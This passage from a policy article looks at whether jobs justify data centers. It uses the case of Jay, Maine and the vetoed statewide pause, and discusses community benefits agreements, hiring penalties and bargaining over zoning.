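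After other plans for the site failed, the town spent two years working on a $550 million data center. The developers expected more than 800 construction jobs and at least 100 permanent ones. The Real Deal (2026) gives 1,000 and 150. Even with only 100 permanent jobs, the investment per job is $5.5 million, less than half that of any data center in the earlier table of announcements. That may be partly because the developers plan to reuse the mill's buildings and its water and power connections.

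In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a bill that would have created the first statewide pause on large data centers. It would have barred state and local agencies from accepting applications for sites of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027, according to Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Rejects First-in-Nation Bill Pausing Data Centers*. Governor Janet Mills asked for an exemption for the town of Jay, but the state House voted it down 115 to 29, according to Tom's Hardware. Mills then vetoed the bill, and the legislature let the veto stand.

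In the veto letter, Mills called a temporary pause "appropriate" and said she would have signed the bill if it had exempted Jay. She also signed a law that excludes data centers from the state's business development tax incentives. The veto was politically risky. Mills was seeking the Democratic nomination for the US Senate, was far behind in the polls, and drew criticism from Democrats and environmentalists, according to Bangor Daily News (2026).

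A hundred jobs are worth much more to Jay than to most places. If they paid $80,000 each, the payroll would be at least $1,600 a year per resident, compared with about $330 in the National Security Institute's median-sized county. Some of the workers would live in neighboring towns, and county studies suggest that rural areas keep few of the jobs a data center brings. But a new employer in Jay is less likely than elsewhere to take workers whom another business needs, and some former mill electricians and mechanics may have many of the right skills.

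The project had attractions besides jobs. Jay had lost more than a fifth of its tax base, the site was already industrial, and the developers said reusing its infrastructure would protect other electricity customers. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce all wrote to Mills in support, but residents didn't vote on the project in November. Jay therefore shows that 100 jobs can help win over local officials when work is scarce and the usual objections are weaker, but the same number might not be enough in a growing suburb where people worry about their power bills.

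Legislators also had a reasonable case for refusing the exemption. Maine has other struggling towns, and if Jay's 100 jobs justified an exemption, another town would probably ask for one.

### Should infrastructure be judged by its payroll?

Many supporters have good reasons that don't depend on permanent jobs. Building unions want the construction work. A farmer near a power line may be able to sell land for far more than it could earn from crops, and that interest is as legitimate as a neighbor's concern about noise. Local officials may want the tax revenue to repair schools or lower other people's taxes. Kassir points out that a data center can be a strong fiscal asset without doing much for the wider local economy. Officials who want one for the revenue should say so instead of promising jobs.

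Some supporters go further and say jobs are the wrong way to judge data centers. Daniel Castro, ITIF's president, compares them to highways, as "essential infrastructure that makes a transformative technology useful at scale". The argument is that nobody rejects a water treatment plant because it employs only 20 people, and that data centers should be judged by the work people everywhere do with the computing, with a low payroll seen as a sign of efficiency.

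The internet services that data centers support, like the jobs at hospitals and software companies that rely on data centers, are a better reason for the country to have them than for a particular town to accept one. A town can refuse a data center and still use the internet, but it may go without clean water if it refuses a water treatment plant. Residents near the site bear most of the noise and lose the land, while the benefits go to users and shareholders everywhere. This is a good reason to compensate the host community, though not necessarily with jobs.

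The infrastructure argument also weakens the case for many subsidies, because companies often get tax breaks in return for promised jobs. A company that asks officials to ignore those jobs when judging its project can't fairly use them to justify a tax break.

Germans seem to accept the comparison with other infrastructure more readily. In a survey for the industry association Bitkom, reported by Silicon Saxony, 82% said data centers are part of basic infrastructure, like electricity, water or roads, and 73% said Germany needs more of them. Most were open to having one nearby, although some municipalities have resisted specific projects. The German government plans to let host municipalities keep a larger share of the business tax that data centers pay. If that raises support further, American states could copy the policy even if data centers created no more jobs.

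### What communities ask for instead

Most voters want specific benefits in return for hosting a project. In a March poll by the communications firm Narrative Strategies (2026), 65% said they would be more supportive of a project that included local hiring. The same share said so for infrastructure funding, and 64% for help with electricity costs. The Rainey Center found that 66% of voters would require a community benefits agreement before construction. In this type of contract, a developer promises the host community benefits such as local jobs, training or payments.

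Kassir advises communities to tie tax breaks to measurable hiring instead of projections, because otherwise they can't recover the tax revenue they gave up. The agreement should specify whether contractors count, how many hours make a job and how long each job must last. If the aim is local hiring, the company should also report where its workers live.

The size of the penalty also matters. Suppose a data center saves $15 million a year through a property tax abatement and delivers 70 of the 100 jobs it promised. A penalty of $20,000 per missing job would cost the company $600,000 a year, less than filling the jobs would, so the company would do better to pay. If the abatement instead shrank in proportion to the missing jobs, the company would lose 30% of it, or $4.5 million a year. That is $150,000 per missing job, well above a typical technician's salary, so hiring would be cheaper.

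Enforcement of job promises has a mixed record. Illinois checks hiring, and most of the promised jobs have appeared, but companies promised so few that they might have created them without the checks. Doña Ana County couldn't tell from Project Jupiter's first annual report whether the local hiring preference had worked. Virginia can demand repayment from companies that miss its job minimum, but the minimum is too low to put much pressure on a large campus.

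A promise of training is even harder to enforce, because a company can run a course and hire none of the people who complete it. A better promise would be that a set number of graduates will still be working at the site a year later.

Guaranteed payments, such as Blackstone's £110 million for a local investment fund in Northumberland, are the simplest to check because it is clear whether the money has arrived. Kassir warns that a large first payment can distract officials from the much larger tax revenue they are waiving over several decades. Payments should therefore grow with the site and continue when the company replaces its servers.

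Communities have the most bargaining power before they approve a project, because a company that already has its permits and power has little reason to agree to a hiring target. Many places already allow data centers on industrial land without a special vote, so a council that waits for an application may be unable to add conditions. Kassir suggests changing the zoning rules before a developer applies, and points out that quick access to the power grid can be worth more to a developer than any tax break. A county or utility that can offer quick access can therefore ask for a lot in return, including a written hiring target.
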